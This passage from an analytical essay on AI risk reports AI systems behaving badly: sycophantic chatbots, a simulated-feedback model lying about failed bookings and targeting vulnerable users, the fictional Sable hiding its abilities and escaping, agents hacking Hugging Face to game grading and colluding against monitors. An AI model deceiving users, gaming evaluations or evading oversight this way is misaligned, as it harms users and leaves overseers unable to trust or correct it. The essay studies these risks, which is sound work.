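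Narayanan and Kapoor take many of the same harms seriously in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They think AI could worsen inequality, concentrate power, weaken the free press and help authoritarian governments. They consider these dangers far more important than misaligned superintelligence, but unlikely to be existential. They trace them to people and organisations pursuing their own interests under capitalism, whereas Kasirzadeh's account relies more on attackers. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they accept that the social effects of a powerful technology are hard to predict, and note that the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers.

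Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kulveit mainly about whether people will stop being needed. They expect human work to consist increasingly of controlling AI, and people to move to tasks that machines don't yet do. If they are right, workers keep their bargaining power and governments keep relying on taxes from their work. But this depends on people exercising real control, because an official who approves whatever an AI system recommends has very little influence, even if their job is to control it.

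### Conflict, resistance and uneven diffusion

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and Kasirzadeh for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios, each loss leads to another, and society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička thinks this is unlikely, because people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers later destroyed threshing machines. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. People who earn their living from the AI industry could organise against them.

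Kasirzadeh mentions resistance, but in her examples it never slows the process down, which supports Jedlička's criticism. When citizens resist surveillance, governments increase it, and the riots after the blackout make recovery harder. Jedlička says that Kulveit and colleagues give little space to revolt because they assume AI-equipped security forces would contain it.

Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread evenly enough for the loss of influence to be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it. The European Union has strong protections for workers, China's Communist Party keeps tight control of the economy, and the United States regulates AI lightly. People may also react before the technology arrives. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of very advanced AI changes society enough to redirect AI's development, much as a rumour of bankruptcy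 can cause a run on a sound bank.

This is a serious gap in the gradual accounts, but filling it doesn't necessarily make the future look safer. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that a suppressed uprising could entrench the existing order for decades. Strikes also work only while employers need the strikers. The screenwriters had leverage in 2023 because studios couldn't make films without them. If Kulveit's mechanism is right, each wave of replacement leaves the next group of protesters weaker, so resistance is most likely to succeed early. Slow and uneven diffusion would help by prolonging that early period and leaving some countries where people are still needed, though those countries would have to withstand competition from the ones that automated.

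Davidson is also hopeful that people could deal with the problems as they appear. But Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, says "gradual" here is like "slow" in "slow takeoff", in that the process is gradual only compared with a sudden takeover. Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt interrupts them. He offers his mechanisms to widen the range of futures people consider, not to predict which one will happen.

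### Measuring lost influence

Adoption figures are a poor measure of disempowerment. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that if everyone uses AI to write all their code, they may have lost control of their software or may simply be getting more done. The same problem affects *Tracking AI Influence*, a website that collects indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society, because that role can grow without people losing influence.

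Formal models have so far captured only part of the idea. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) defines human economic power as the share of all labour income that goes to people. If workers earn $800 billion and AI labour brings in $200 billion, the figure is 0.8. If wages then halve and AI's income quadruples, it falls to a third. The model assumes that wages fall exponentially as AI labour grows, so the collapse it predicts follows from that assumption. It also leaves out dividends and votes. A billionaire who lives entirely on investments would have no economic power by this definition, so it measures the position of workers more than that of humanity as a whole.

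*Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort users' picture of reality or lead them to judgements and actions that don't reflect their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. That is reassuring about most conversations, but even a small rate affects many people when use is so widespread. The study offers little evidence about whether people are losing influence over institutions, because someone could get excellent advice from a chatbot every day while their government had less and less reason to listen to them.

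A better test for institutions would check whether human oversight still changes anything. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests sending overseers AI decisions that they ought to reject and seeing whether they do. If a benefits office added 100 plainly wrong refusals to its officials' work and they approved 95, their review would be giving applicants little protection. A reader of the post warned that this test would miss other failures, such as an official who spots the mistake but keeps quiet for fear of liability, or an office that takes months to act on a correct report.

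Governments already publish some of the figures needed to test the tax chain, including the share of their revenue that comes from wages and consumption. Researchers could compare that share with how often policy follows majority opinion when the largest taxpayers want something else. If both measures fell together in countries that had automated heavily, but not in similar countries that hadn't, that would be much better evidence for Kulveit's mechanism than any count of AI users.

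## Models trained on feedback from their users

Users give AI power by putting it to work, and they can also shape its aims through their feedback. If they reward the wrong things, training on that feedback could make a product misaligned by reinforcing behavior that people like. It is less clear that having more users makes the problem worse.

### From a rating to a training signal

A company collects conversations along with what each user did next, such as clicking a thumbs-up or writing another message. It then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict that reaction from the text. The chatbot writes several answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and further training, called reinforcement learning, makes the high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a mixture of such rewards for ChatGPT, based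 on whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The weight on each reward affects how the model behaves.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's main reward model learned from paid annotators who chose the more engaging of two answers. If the two answers score *r*₁ and *r*₂, the model predicts that people will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)), so an answer that scores one point higher has about a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. Smaller models predicted what users would do, including whether they would write again within ten minutes.

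Retention, meaning whether people keep coming back, mostly affects models through A/B tests, in which a company gives randomly chosen users the new version, gives others the old one, and compares what they do. Meta usually gave each version 10 per cent of its traffic for a week and measured how often people used the characters and how much they did with them. Seven of the eight versions it tested after launch did better than the version they replaced, by up to 8.8 per cent on the first measure and 19.4 per cent on the second. Retention can shape a model this way even if no reward model predicts it, because the company keeps the versions people return to and builds on them.

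Some developers look for a quick user reaction that predicts retention. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses "love" reactions as the main reward because they correlate with long-term retention. Over ten past updates, its reward model's predictions of the "love" reaction rate had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate. The paper also warns that this reward, used alone, would mostly capture positive tone.

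### Why approval differs from benefit

People rate an answer soon after reading it, while the benefit or harm may take months to appear. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may rate an encouraging answer highly and run out of money months later.

The timing of a click can also distort the signal. Nie and colleagues found that users often gave a thumbs-up to the model's final answer but not to its clarifying questions, so a model trained to predict those clicks rated long answers above useful clarifying questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, so the signal rewarded flattery. Meta decided that these signals were too easy to exploit to use directly in reinforcement learning, and used them only to help choose example answers for training.

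Retention has a similar problem, since people may return to a service because it helps them or because they find it hard to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines chatbots that answer a goodbye with a manipulative message, and tests whether people stay out of enjoyment, curiosity, guilt or anger, all of which would count as success in a retention figure.

Sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, can cause harm that users' ratings of a chatbot would not record. In the experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), it made dealing with other humans less appealing. The researchers instructed the model to be sycophantic, so the experiments are evidence about the effects of sycophancy, not about how it arises in training.

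### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of memory, fresher data and an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed these changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the changes were released together, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed on their own.

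OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model without real users, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it required before a launch measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about tone than sycophancy. OpenAI gave the positive test results more weight than the testers' unease and launched the new version.

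OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it could see a problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good.

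Those changes address the failure fairly directly. But long-term satisfaction is also an imperfect target, because a person who has come to depend on a chatbot might be satisfied with it for years.

The fault also seems to be older than the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails in March from people who'd had incredible conversations with ChatGPT. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes their finding that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had raised concerns. Managers overruled the team when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. According to The Decoder, the investigation found that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success. It also identified nearly 50 mental health crises among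 users, including nine hospitalisations and three deaths. A list of cases can't show how many would have happened without the chatbot, and the April version was in use for only a few days. But the March emails suggest that restoring the earlier version didn't remove the whole problem.

### An experiment with simulated users

Months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reported a more extreme version of this fault in simulation. The researchers started with a small open-weight chatbot that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards answers the users liked and away from those they disliked, then let it talk to users again.

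Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. The chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage violence, theft or drug use when the user wanted to hear it.

Most real users wouldn't reward a therapy chatbot for encouraging them to steal. The researchers therefore ran the therapy setting again with only 2 per cent of users "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from cues in the conversation and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The original cues described the gameable users as gullible or dependent, but the result held without those descriptions. Paid annotators are harder to exploit this way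 because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

Two remedies worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. It improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests, which made the model look safer than it was. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and instead tried to talk people out of travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often changed little after training on user feedback. When only 2 per cent of therapy users were vulnerable, the scores were no different from the original model's.

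The main weakness of the experiment is that the researchers decided how the simulated users would react. They admit that one setting was unrealistic because users who followed harmful advice then had a good experience and rated the chatbot well, but they argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real people give such ratings. That is plausible, but a commercial chatbot is also rewarded for accuracy and safety, and those rewards could outweigh the approval of a small group. The GPT-4o episode suggests that such rewards can limit sycophancy until somebody changes the balance between them and user approval.

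### Ratings in real conversations

Real ratings show some of the same pattern. Besides its main sample, *Who's in Charge?* examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with a moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions received a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief because of the AI, but well below average when users had acted on its advice against their own values, probably because many of them already regretted it. Approval therefore seems least reliable when users don't know that anything has gone wrong.

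This comparison is limited because nobody knows how the same people would have rated a better answer, and because users choose which conversations to rate.

The researchers then tested whether a reward model passes this bias on. They wrote 360 prompts likely to produce disempowering answers, had a Claude model answer each one 32 times, and selected the answers that scored highest on Anthropic's ordinary reward model, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting more strongly for high scores didn't much change the share of disempowering answers. A company can evidently avoid copying the bias in its users' feedback, but this reward model didn't correct the problem either.

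### Does the pressure grow with the number of users?

The best argument that it does is statistical. A company can only select for an improvement that it can distinguish from chance. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation and Measurement* (2024) gives a common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group of an A/B test:

*n* ≈ 16σ²/δ²

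Here δ is the difference the company wants to detect, and σ² is the variance within one group. The usual standards are a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. They give a multiplier of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 15.7, which is rounded to 16.

Suppose half of users approve of the current version. A yes-or-no outcome with probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 here, so the rule becomes *n* ≈ 4/δ². For a rise from 50 to 50.1 per cent, δ is 0.001, so the company needs about 4 million users in each group to detect it. The last column of this table is based on the assumption that each group gets 10 per cent of users, as in Meta's tests.

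| Rise in approval | Users in each group | Users the product needs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| 1 percentage point | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 4 million | 40 million |
| 0.01 percentage points | 400 million | 4 billion |

These figures count only people who give a rating, which most users rarely do. Retention figures cover all users, which is one reason companies like them.

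A company with a very large number of users can therefore select for changes whose effects are too small for a company with few users to detect. It could test fifty slightly warmer phrasings one at a time and keep each one that raised approval by 0.1 points. If all fifty did and the effects added up, approval would rise by 5 points without any single change looking important. A small company could test all fifty together with 1,600 users in each group, but it wouldn't know which ones had helped.

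The advantage of having more users grows slowly, because detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many users. Large effects can be detected with few users. OpenAI tested its April update on a small number of users, and the results suggested that they liked it.

Scale may matter more for learning about unusual users. Suppose one user in 10,000 would reward a dangerous answer. A product with 10,000 rated conversations would yield about one such example for training, while a product with 100 million would yield about 10,000. Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the targeting weakened as the vulnerable group got smaller, though they didn't test a group this rare.

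The same precision could help a company find harm. According to *Who's in Charge?*, 0.076 per cent of conversations had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality. If a company could reliably identify such conversations, then by the rule above it could detect a doubling of that rate with roughly 30,000 conversations in each group, far fewer than the 4 million needed to find the tiny rise in approval. Having many users lets a company select more precisely for whatever it chooses.

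Evidence on how chatbots have changed is mixed. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured flattery and agreement across 30 tasks and found that chatbots were sycophantic on average, but had not become substantially more so over time. Sycophancy probably would have increased if pressure from a growing number of users were the main influence. *Who's in Charge?* found that, among conversations that users rated, those with disempowerment potential became more common, even within the riskiest topics. It is unclear whether the models changed or different people began giving ratings. Companies have also started training against sycophancy, which could hide growing pressure towards it.

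Scale also has a commercial effect that is easy to confuse with this pressure. When millions of people pay for a product, a small rise in retention is worth a lot of money, so managers have more reason to trust a favourable test over a worried employee. But a start-up with 20,000 users and three months of funding left may be even keener to keep its users.

The number of people harmed also grows with use, even if the model never changes. At the same rate of 0.076 per cent, a product with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases a day, and one with 100,000 conversations would have about 76.

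### The same fault without public users

Training on simulated users' ratings can produce a very similar fault in a model that has no real users. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A language model simulated an audience of 20 characters, who chose between competing messages, and the researchers trained each model on the winning messages. Deception usually increased, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One model learned to describe a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

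The increases were often small in absolute terms, though large relative to the original rates. One model's share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, while the other's fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent. Misleading sales pitches remained below 3 per cent for both. Competing for an audience made the model less honest in nine of the ten comparisons between a trained model and its original.

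El and Zou also checked whether real people agreed with the simulated audience. In 925 comparisons, people preferred one trained model's pitches to the original version's 56.2 per cent of the time. A developer could therefore make a model more persuasive to humans, and slightly more deceptive, before the public has used it.

A learned reward model can also go wrong on its own. For the twelfth version of Meta's chatbot, the reward model trained on user conversations preferred the new answers to the old ones 70.7 per cent of the time, well above the usual range. But in a live test, people who used the characters engaged with them 2.9 per cent less. The test revealed that the chatbot had learned to exploit errors in the reward model. Public users helped to correct this fault, but only because it reduced engagement, so the same test would have missed a fault that they enjoyed.

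Real users make this kind of training more effective. Meta found that training on prompts that users sent to the latest version of its model, instead of older prompts, raised the depth of engagement by 10.6 per cent. But if AI were equally capable and almost nobody used it, a company could still create the misaligned aim with simulated users or a faulty reward model. Christiano's concern about models that learn to please a grader also applies inside a laboratory. Low adoption would mainly limit how many people such a model could mislead.

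### Widespread harm or catastrophe

A chatbot that tells people what they want to hear can feed delusions and damage relationships for many people. In April 2025, ChatGPT had one default personality for 500 million weekly users, so a single faulty update could reach a large share of them at once. OpenAI reversed one such update that month within days. The harm would become catastrophic only if the AI gained power of its own or people lost the ability to undo the damage.

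The training described here doesn't obviously produce a power-seeking system. It rewards approval within a conversation, which gives a model little reason to wait years for an opportunity or copy itself to another computer. When Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much. They expect better methods for long-term training to make manipulation more effective. Training a system to keep somebody subscribed for a year would give it more reason to plan ahead, but that is still far from trying to overthrow a government.

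The fault could be more dangerous if it spread beyond the behaviour that users rewarded. Williams and colleagues found that harmful habits learned in one setting often appeared in others. A model that had learned to lie about bookings might also lie about the results of a safety test. Their evidence comes from small models, so it is a reason to check larger ones for this but a weak guide to how often it would happen.

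A flattering assistant could also contribute to a catastrophe through a few important users. If it assured a head of government that a military plan was sound, or the head of an AI company that a risky model was ready, the number of other people using it would hardly matter. The immediate danger would come from a bad human decision, and the scenario would become a takeover only if the AI used such influence for its own ends.

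For most users, then, this looks like a route to widespread harm that companies can still correct. Correcting it may become harder as people grow attached to the product. Fortune (2026) reports that some users protested when OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, partly because they found its successor cold. Only about 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users still used the old model every day, so the company could retire it despite their objections. The choice would have been much harder if half of its customers had felt the same way.

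## Takeover by a single system that has not been released

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, devotes one of its three parts to Sable, an imagined system that starts working against its developer before it has any customers. By contrast, OpenAI could retire GPT-4o because few people still depended on it and the model did nothing to prevent it.

The story depends on the claim that AI progress won't stop at human level, which the two also defend in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). One of the examples there is the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Go suits this kind of progress unusually well because a program can play millions of practice games against itself, whereas research on a virus has to wait for experiments. The example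 is therefore better evidence for rapid gains in programming or hacking, which a computer can practise alone, than in biology and manufacturing, which Sable also needs.

### What Sable needs at each stage

The fictional company Galvanic gives Sable a large set of mathematical problems and runs it for sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs. Sable reasons mostly in long lists of numbers instead of words. By the book's figures, which the video channel AI in Context collected, it produces more than a trillion of these lists. If each were worth one English word, a person would need 14,000 years to think them all.

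During the run, Sable's thinking changes so much that safeguards that worked on earlier models no longer catch it. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, but holds back because a proof would attract attention. Copies of it later leave the company. According to the summary in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026), Sable then creates a virus, and people desperate for a cure give it computing power and access to physical resources. It uses these to become more intelligent, then pursues its goals with robots or nanotechnology until humans can no longer live on Earth.

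| Stage | What the system must be able to do | What it needs from the outside world |
|---|---|---|
| It develops aims of its own | Make long plans and understand its situation | Nothing beyond its developer's computers |
| It hides those aims and some of its abilities | Predict what its developers will notice | Developers who trust their tests |
| Copies of it run outside the company | Overcome the company's security | Networked computers with suitable chips |
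| It gathers resources and helpers | Get money, and persuade or deceive people | Banks, online services and people who will work for it |
| It causes a pandemic and offers to help | Do biology better than human experts | Laboratories and people who carry out its requests |
| It replaces human industry | Design and run robots and factories | Electricity, materials, machines and time |

### If the public used no AI

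If AI were just as capable but the public didn't use it, the first two stages wouldn't change, because they happen inside Galvanic. The next two need computers, banks and people who do paid work for strangers online, all of which existed before modern AI. This leaves open how an AI could earn or steal money, but the people it dealt with wouldn't have to be AI users.

If nobody paid to use AI, though, Sable would have fewer places to run, because cloud companies own large numbers of AI chips to serve paying customers. A system that needed 200,000 GPUs might find enough of them only in its developer's data centre. In the story, Galvanic also makes a smaller version of Sable, which Sable secretly shapes to suit itself. Companies make smaller versions largely because they are cheaper to sell, so without customers Sable would lose a convenient way to spread, but it would still have its other copies.

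The pandemic stage would probably change the most. People who had never used AI might hesitate to let it direct laboratories. But patients rarely ask how a company discovered a drug, and a desperate government might accept help it would normally refuse. People in the story hand over computing power after the virus appears, so Sable creates much of the adoption it needs. If an emergency could reverse years of public reluctance in a few weeks, that reluctance would be a weak defence.

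What remains is networked computers, human helpers, factories and a power supply. A society could provide all four without using any AI.

The break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests are some evidence that a model can affect the outside world before release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four, one of them by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect AI to spread slowly like earlier technologies, admit in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are developing and evaluating models. They still see the year's incidents mainly as security failures, and note that the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. The incidents make Sable's escape more plausible, but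 they are not evidence that a model could do what Sable does next.

### A small team, or a world full of weaker AI

Sable needs an enormous data centre, which only a few companies could afford. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, drops that requirement in *Foom & Doom* (2025). He expects today's language models to be overtaken by a new kind of AI that learns more like the human brain. A brain runs on about 20 watts and learns from a single lifetime of experience, so he thinks this AI might need no more than one chip to match one person.

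Byrnes also expects very little warning. He thinks perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate a version that looked irrelevant from one that far exceeded humans. A team of ten could do thirty person-years of work in three years, without a product to sell. He therefore thinks this kind of AI probably won't be deployed before it becomes superintelligent, and that it will arrive in a world not very different from today's. If he is right, figures on how many firms use language models would be almost useless for judging the danger.

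The weak point is that nobody has found this method. The brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but researchers may not discover how to do it soon, and their first attempt may not be efficient. Early versions of a technology are usually wasteful, and engineers spend years improving them. During those years the new AI might need as much computing power as Sable, and other people would have time to notice it.

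In Richard Ngo's 2024 sketch, by contrast, weaker AI is already in wide use. Businesses may have automated their warehouses, and officials may be used to acting on an AI's advice. The new system is better than the best humans at almost any task on a computer, but only the company that trained it uses it.

The takeover in Ngo's sketch could begin without earlier adoption of the weaker systems, but it would be harder to complete. The stronger system could still deceive its developer and spread to other computers. It would then have to persuade people who weren't used to taking instructions from AI, and it would have fewer machines to control.

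### Dependence on human industry

If a system like Sable killed nearly everyone too early, it would cut off its own power. Power stations would soon lack fuel, operators and spare parts, and electricity grids could start to fail within days. The system's chips would last longer, but replacing them requires factories that cost billions of dollars and depend on suppliers in many countries.

The system would therefore need enough robots to replace human workers, or an economy that already ran largely without people. Either would usually come about through companies buying a great deal of AI. If this objection is right, even a takeover that starts in secret could cause human extinction only after AI had been widely adopted.

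Greater intelligence may not remove the delay. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to production at scale. Better planning could have shortened that, but engineers would still have had to build factories, test parts and learn from their mistakes. A new technology, such as tiny self-replicating machines, might need even more experiments, because nobody has the data to simulate it properly yet.

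Widespread adoption of robots could shorten the time an AI would still need people. A rough calculation with invented figures assumes that keeping a basic industrial economy going takes 100 million robots, and that robots can double their number every six months by building more. An AI that started with 100,000 robots would need people for about ten doublings, or five years. If businesses had already bought 10 million, it would need people for just over three doublings, or about 20 months. The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. If each doubling took two years, the AI that started with 100,000 robots would need people for about 20 years.

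The main reply is that the system could keep people alive while it built a replacement for them. It could pay, deceive or threaten them, and workers in a robot factory wouldn't have to know who their real employer was. Sable does something like this when it gets people to give it resources during the pandemic. Byrnes points out that Stalin gained dictatorial power without superhuman intelligence. Stalin didn't have to build an economy, because millions of people kept running the farms and railways.

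But Stalin took years to do it, and he already held a senior post in the Communist Party. An unreleased model would start from a much worse position. While it depended on people, it would have to keep its plans secret or make itself too powerful to stop. Police might trace its money, a helper might talk, or another company might build a rival system. The reply shows that takeover could still be possible without an automated economy, but such a takeover would be slower and give people more chances to prevent it.

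Byrnes's second reply doesn't require people. He imagines that everyone has died, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip connected to a solar panel and controls two robots. Solar panels can work for 30 years and well-kept chips for decades. The robots could collect more of both from empty houses, build more robots and eventually make new chips by a slower, simpler method than today's factories use. One critic had argued that losing the power grid would stop such an AI within two weeks. After Byrnes explained that it wouldn't use the grid, the critic agreed that it could rebuild the supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

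This reply works much better for Byrnes's AI than for Sable. A modern AI chip uses roughly a kilowatt, including cooling, so Sable's 200,000 GPUs would draw about 200 megawatts, about as much as 150,000 American homes. A few solar panels couldn't supply that. A smaller version of Sable might run on much less power, but it would also have to be good enough at practical engineering to repair unfamiliar machines without help.

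The need for industry is therefore a serious objection to a quick takeover by a system like Sable in an economy with few robots. The objection is weaker if the AI can wait, if it needs very little computing power, or if companies have already automated much of the economy, as they might have in Ngo's world. In either case, it is mainly a reason to doubt extinction, because an AI could take control from governments and still need people for decades.

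### Barak's case for a more gradual chain

Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, thinks the Sable scenario requires too sudden a jump in capability. He finds *AI 2027* much more realistic. In that scenario, each AI system helps build and align a stronger successor, inside companies and national-security institutions that resemble real ones. He can't fully rule it out, but recent experience makes him think it is less likely, and he expects warning signs along the way.

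Barak's other reason is that although today's systems are dishonest, ignore instructions and cheat, their failures are usually related to the task. A model that has to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests, but it doesn't generally pretend to work on the program while pursuing some unrelated plan. He calls this "bounded misalignment". As long as it holds, a company can use one model to watch another, because the two have no hidden aim in common and so no reason to collude.

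Barak cites an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry as evidence that models could already manage long plans. A summary of the model's reasoning filled 125 pages. If long-term planning were enough to produce scheming, researchers might have expected to see scheming by now. He accepts that it could still emerge in more capable models, and that testing for it will get harder as models become more aware of their situation.

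Details that emerged after his essay support part of this argument and weaken another part. In the best-known incident of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan describe this and other cases in which agents communicated despite restrictions. Trying to get a better grade is closely related to the task, so the attack fits Barak's description. But *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) emphasises that swarms of agents worked together to cheat and acquire resources. If copies of a model will break rules together for a better score, using one copy to monitor another is less reassuring, even if none of them has the goal of taking over the world.

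The Sable scenario may also depend less on the sudden jump than it appears to. The book gives Sable several abilities that current models lack, including human-like long-term memory and a way to think as one mind across all 200,000 GPUs. In its video version, AI in Context replaced the single mind with many separate copies that reason in words, to show that a similar danger might not require a major technical breakthrough. This makes the system more familiar, but it also gives Galvanic a better chance of reading what the copies are planning.

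Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu object more broadly in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offers parables and vague theory where readers would expect evidence. The criticism is fair if anyone treats Sable as a forecast. A story can show how one event might lead to another and which conditions each step requires, but not how probable the whole sequence is. That also applies to *AI 2027*, however realistic its institutions are.

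Barak's preferred scenario, a chain of systems that build their successors, requires heavy internal use but still no public release. A company or government could keep that use secret. He worries about this kind of use even without scheming. If AI systems do the research that produces the next generation, he expects misalignment to shrink or grow from one generation to the next, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if it stayed exactly the same. He is optimistic that companies can make it shrink with enough investment, but says this remains to be seen.

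### METR's review of Anthropic's risk assessment

Companies now have to judge whether their own unreleased models are dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models it had on 15 July 2026. The most capable was an internal model called "Model 2", slightly stronger overall than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic considered misalignment more likely to cause a catastrophe through its own use of its models than through customers' use of them.

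Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

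Limited capability is good protection against this kind of takeover, because a model that can't carry out a long plan without making obvious mistakes can't do what Sable does, whatever its aims. But each stronger model weakens that protection, even if nobody outside the company ever uses it. Anthropic would then have to rely more on the safeguards and training that the METR researchers found less convincing.

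A safety argument that depends on limited capability could go out of date within months, because capabilities are growing quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. On METR's tasks, most of which involve software, the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models have reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set. At that rate, 27 hours would become roughly 270 in a year, or almost seven 40-hour weeks. The trend may not last that long, and a model that finishes half of its seven-week software projects is not necessarily able to overpower a government.

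It is also hard to tell how close a model is to the limit. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and couldn't establish an upper bound on what the model could do. It judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident answer would take more time and information. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own assessment that capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

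In November, after seeing much more of Anthropic's private data, METR reached a similarly mixed conclusion in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to seize control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over the next few months.

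Slow adoption might leave companies with less money for training, but it would not make an existing model less capable. METR's *June 2026 progress report* favours assessing a whole company at regular intervals over testing each model when it goes on sale. In July 2026, testing models only at release would have missed Model 2.

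## AI 2027: a race that speeds up both research and deployment

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, an unreleased model also turns against its developer, but it stays at the company and waits for people to give it more responsibility instead of trying to escape like Sable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published the scenario in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The race between their countries first pushes OpenBrain to hand its research to AI, and later pushes both governments to let AI run weapons programmes and factories.

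*AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, but its writers don't expect the details to come true. Lifland said in AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team tried to get the broad course of events right, then had to fill in specifics they knew were unlikely. He recalled giving the goals they chose for the AI perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance of being the right ones.

### OpenBrain automates its research

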